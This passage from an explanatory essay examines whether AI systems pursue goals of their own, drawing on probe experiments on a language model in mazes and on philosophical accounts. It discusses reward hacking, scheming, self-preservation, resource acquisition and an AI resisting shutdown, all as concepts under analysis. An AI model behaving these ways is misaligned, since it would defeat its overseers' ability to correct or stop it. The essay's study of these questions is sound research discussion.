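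The only goal in the prompt was to reach the exit, so something else must have drawn the model to the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. This looks like a small case of what Soares predicted, a target that nobody set. However, the prompt also included an explanation of what keys and doors were, so the model may have taken the key in case it was needed. That would be a mistake about how to reach the exit, not a separate want.

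The researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that learns to read information from the model's internal activity. For each square, the probe identified whether the activity represented a wall, an open space, the exit or the model's own position. It was right about 70% of the time, and 76% at best. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted signals was right 39% of the time in the same mazes. The better probe tended to mark several squares around the exit as the exit, but its best single guess was on average less than two squares away, even in the largest mazes, so the model seems to have represented the maze's layout approximately.

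The researchers could therefore compare the model's mistakes with the map they had decoded from it, which is the kind of comparison needed for the mouse in the maze without cheese. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. But a map that misplaces the exit by a square or two will make some wrong steps look right by chance, and in the densest mazes, where the model made the most mistakes, the figure was only 37%. Overall, the model's steps fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded map (about 87% against 83%), so the probe probably missed some of the model's information about the maze. When the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the exit and the model, the steps fitted the map better than the real maze, though allowing more positions makes any step more likely to count as right.

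Arghal and colleagues used another probe to try to read the model's plans. It predicted the model's next step correctly 42% of the time before the model reasoned in words and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for a random guess. It predicted five steps in a row better before the reasoning, when it got 7% completely right. A random guess would be right about 0.1% of the time, but this is easy to beat because routes often run straight for several squares. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad view of the maze and a rough plan towards its next action. They cite several studies from 2025 that also found signs of planning ahead in language models and other kinds of network.

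A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the map, the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity recorded on a maze where the exit or the model was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at the symbols for the maze or just before the answer. Changing one layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect. These preliminary experiments leave it uncertain whether the decoded map guides the model's steps.

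A clearer case is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues studied in 2023. It was trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, not to win, and it developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions. A system can therefore represent a game in some detail without trying to win it, so finding such a representation in a network does not show that the network has a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then trained probes to identify which task a network had learned from its connection strengths. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because networks can do the same task in many different ways, so no particular arrangement of connections corresponds to a goal.

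Their result shows that these probes could not find a pattern common to all the networks with the same task, but something inside each network could still determine what that network does. Two factories could wire their torpedoes differently, and an engineer could still work out from either circuit which way that torpedo would turn. Probing was also easier in Arghal's case, because the probes read the activity of a single model while it was working. A network that sorts points is also a poor example of something with a goal, because it has no obstacles to get round.

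Rajcic and Søgaard make a better point when they cite a study of mice by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, in which brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task whose goals could vary. An animal might learn how such tasks unfold and reach its goal reliably without any cell that stands for the goal, so researchers shouldn't assume they will find one. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to put AI agents into realistic simulations and see how persistent they are. This would test for wanting in Soares's sense, even if they called it something else.

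### Denials that the goals are the machine's own

Several recent writers deny that machines can have goals of their own. They have better reasons than the complaint that a program is "just mathematics", which Byrnes criticised. But their claim might mean either that a machine won't persist in pursuing anything or that the goals it pursues are somebody else's.

Soto and Sonnenschein attribute any apparent agency in a machine to the people who made it. Their argument is partly historical, since a flame can start by itself but every organism comes from an earlier organism. They also argue that we can't separate what an organism does from its materials, whereas the same program can run on different hardware. Neither point implies that a machine will give up when something gets in its way. They think that AI systems might have very harmful consequences, for which their designers and users would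 be entirely responsible. So they can accept that a machine pursues goals while denying that the goals are its own.

A system's history doesn't seem to settle who owns a goal, for the same reason that it didn't matter whether chemists had assembled the bacterium. Soto and Sonnenschein have a stronger argument when they ask whether an AI system or its creator would decide if the system's action had succeeded. When GPT-OSS-20B goes after a useless key, we call this a mistake because the prompt told it to reach the exit. It is hard to think of a standard of the model's own by which fetching the key went well or badly. If Jonas was right, a bacterium has such a standard because it starves when it fails to find food.

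Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, looks for the difference in physics. He thinks that living things are driven by a tendency to spread out over many possible states, within limits that their structure sets. One formal version of this idea is empowerment, which measures how much control an agent's actions A give it over the resulting state S:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the state, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. Suppose the walker stands in the open and picks each of its four moves equally often. It could end up on any of four squares, so H(S) is 2 bits. Each move has only one possible result, so H(S|A) is 0, and the difference is 2 bits. In a dead end, where the walker can only step back or stay put, the difference is at most 1 bit. If walls surround it, the difference is 0. An agent that maximises empowerment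 will therefore tend to avoid dead ends, whatever else it is trying to do.

A digital computer can calculate this too, but Kiefer thinks a program that did so would still not want anything. Engineers build digital circuits so that small random fluctuations make no difference, because otherwise the program would fail. He argues that in a living thing, such fluctuations in the parts help produce the actions of the whole. He compares a digital computer to a sign made of burning letters. The fire has a life of its own, but it contributes nothing to the message, which would be the same in electric lights.

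Kiefer thinks his view predicts reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess might turn off its camera. A person can stimulate her own brain with drugs, but she may also have reasons to refuse, and she can sometimes change what drives her. By contrast, Kiefer thinks a system governed by a fixed reward has no reason to do anything other than raise that reward.

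He seems to be denying that such a system owns its goals more than that it pursues them. He expects a capable one to increase its reward in any way it can, which is persistent pursuit by Soares's definition. Yet he also doubts that such systems will develop into successful schemers, and suggests that they may contain no coherent agent at all. These views are difficult to reconcile, since a system that keeps finding new ways to raise its reward might well find that scheming is one of them.

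It is also not obvious why random fluctuations should matter so much. Kiefer mentions a suggestion that engineers could take a first step towards living agency by getting a program's random numbers from a physical source instead of a fixed rule. But if the rule were good enough, the walker would behave the same way with either source. Kiefer would reply that the randomness has to run through the whole system, as it does in an organism. He then needs to say what such a system would do that a good simulation of it would not. His view makes unpredictability central to wanting, as the everyday idea does, though it isn't vitalism, because he thinks people could build machines of the right sort.

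Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts provides another reason to deny that a machine's goals are its own. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains the distinction with a wooden bed. The wood can burn or rot because of what wood is, but nothing in it tends towards being slept on. People impose that purpose on it. Fourie thinks that designers, trainers and users likewise impose ends on AI systems, sometimes several at once, and that these ends can conflict.

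He then uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is what must be in place for an end to come about. A saw must be made of something hard to cut wood, though nothing requires saws to exist. Similarly, a system must keep running and have enough resources to complete a long task, whoever gave it the task. Fourie therefore regards tendencies towards self-preservation and acquiring resources as features that people will have to manage, rather than faults they can remove. His account is compatible with Soares's, because a machine whose ends all come from other people could still treat a shutdown as an obstacle.

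The comparison with a bed works less well for the ends themselves, because a carpenter decides what shape the bed will be, but nobody decided that GPT-OSS-20B should head for useless keys. Fourie allows for this. He thinks training, users and surroundings can combine by accident to produce behaviour that the imposed end does not explain. But the more such tendencies a system had, and the more stable they were, the less clear it would be why they belonged to its makers.

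*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, develops Dennett's late-career suggestion that a real mind needs parts that themselves care about something in a simpler way. A typical company still aims to make a profit after it replaces an employee, but the aims of a club of volunteers change when members join or leave, because those aims come from what the members want. On this view, the Go-playing program AlphaGo is like the company, and language models may be too. They have complex models of the world, but none of their parts cares how things turn out. The argument does not rule out a machine made of parts that do care.

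Unlike the other accounts, this one treats whether a system's goals are its own as evidence of how it will pursue them. A system that is indifferent to its goals should be easier to shut down, and one that cares about them is more likely to fight for them. Soares's argument implies that caring makes no difference, because a system that has learned to overcome obstacles of every kind will also try to overcome an attempt to shut it down. The chess program that ignores an overturned board fits both views, because none of its parts cares about the game and it has no way to notice what has happened. A better test would be a system that can recognise and resist an attempt to shut it down, but whose parts have nothing at stake.
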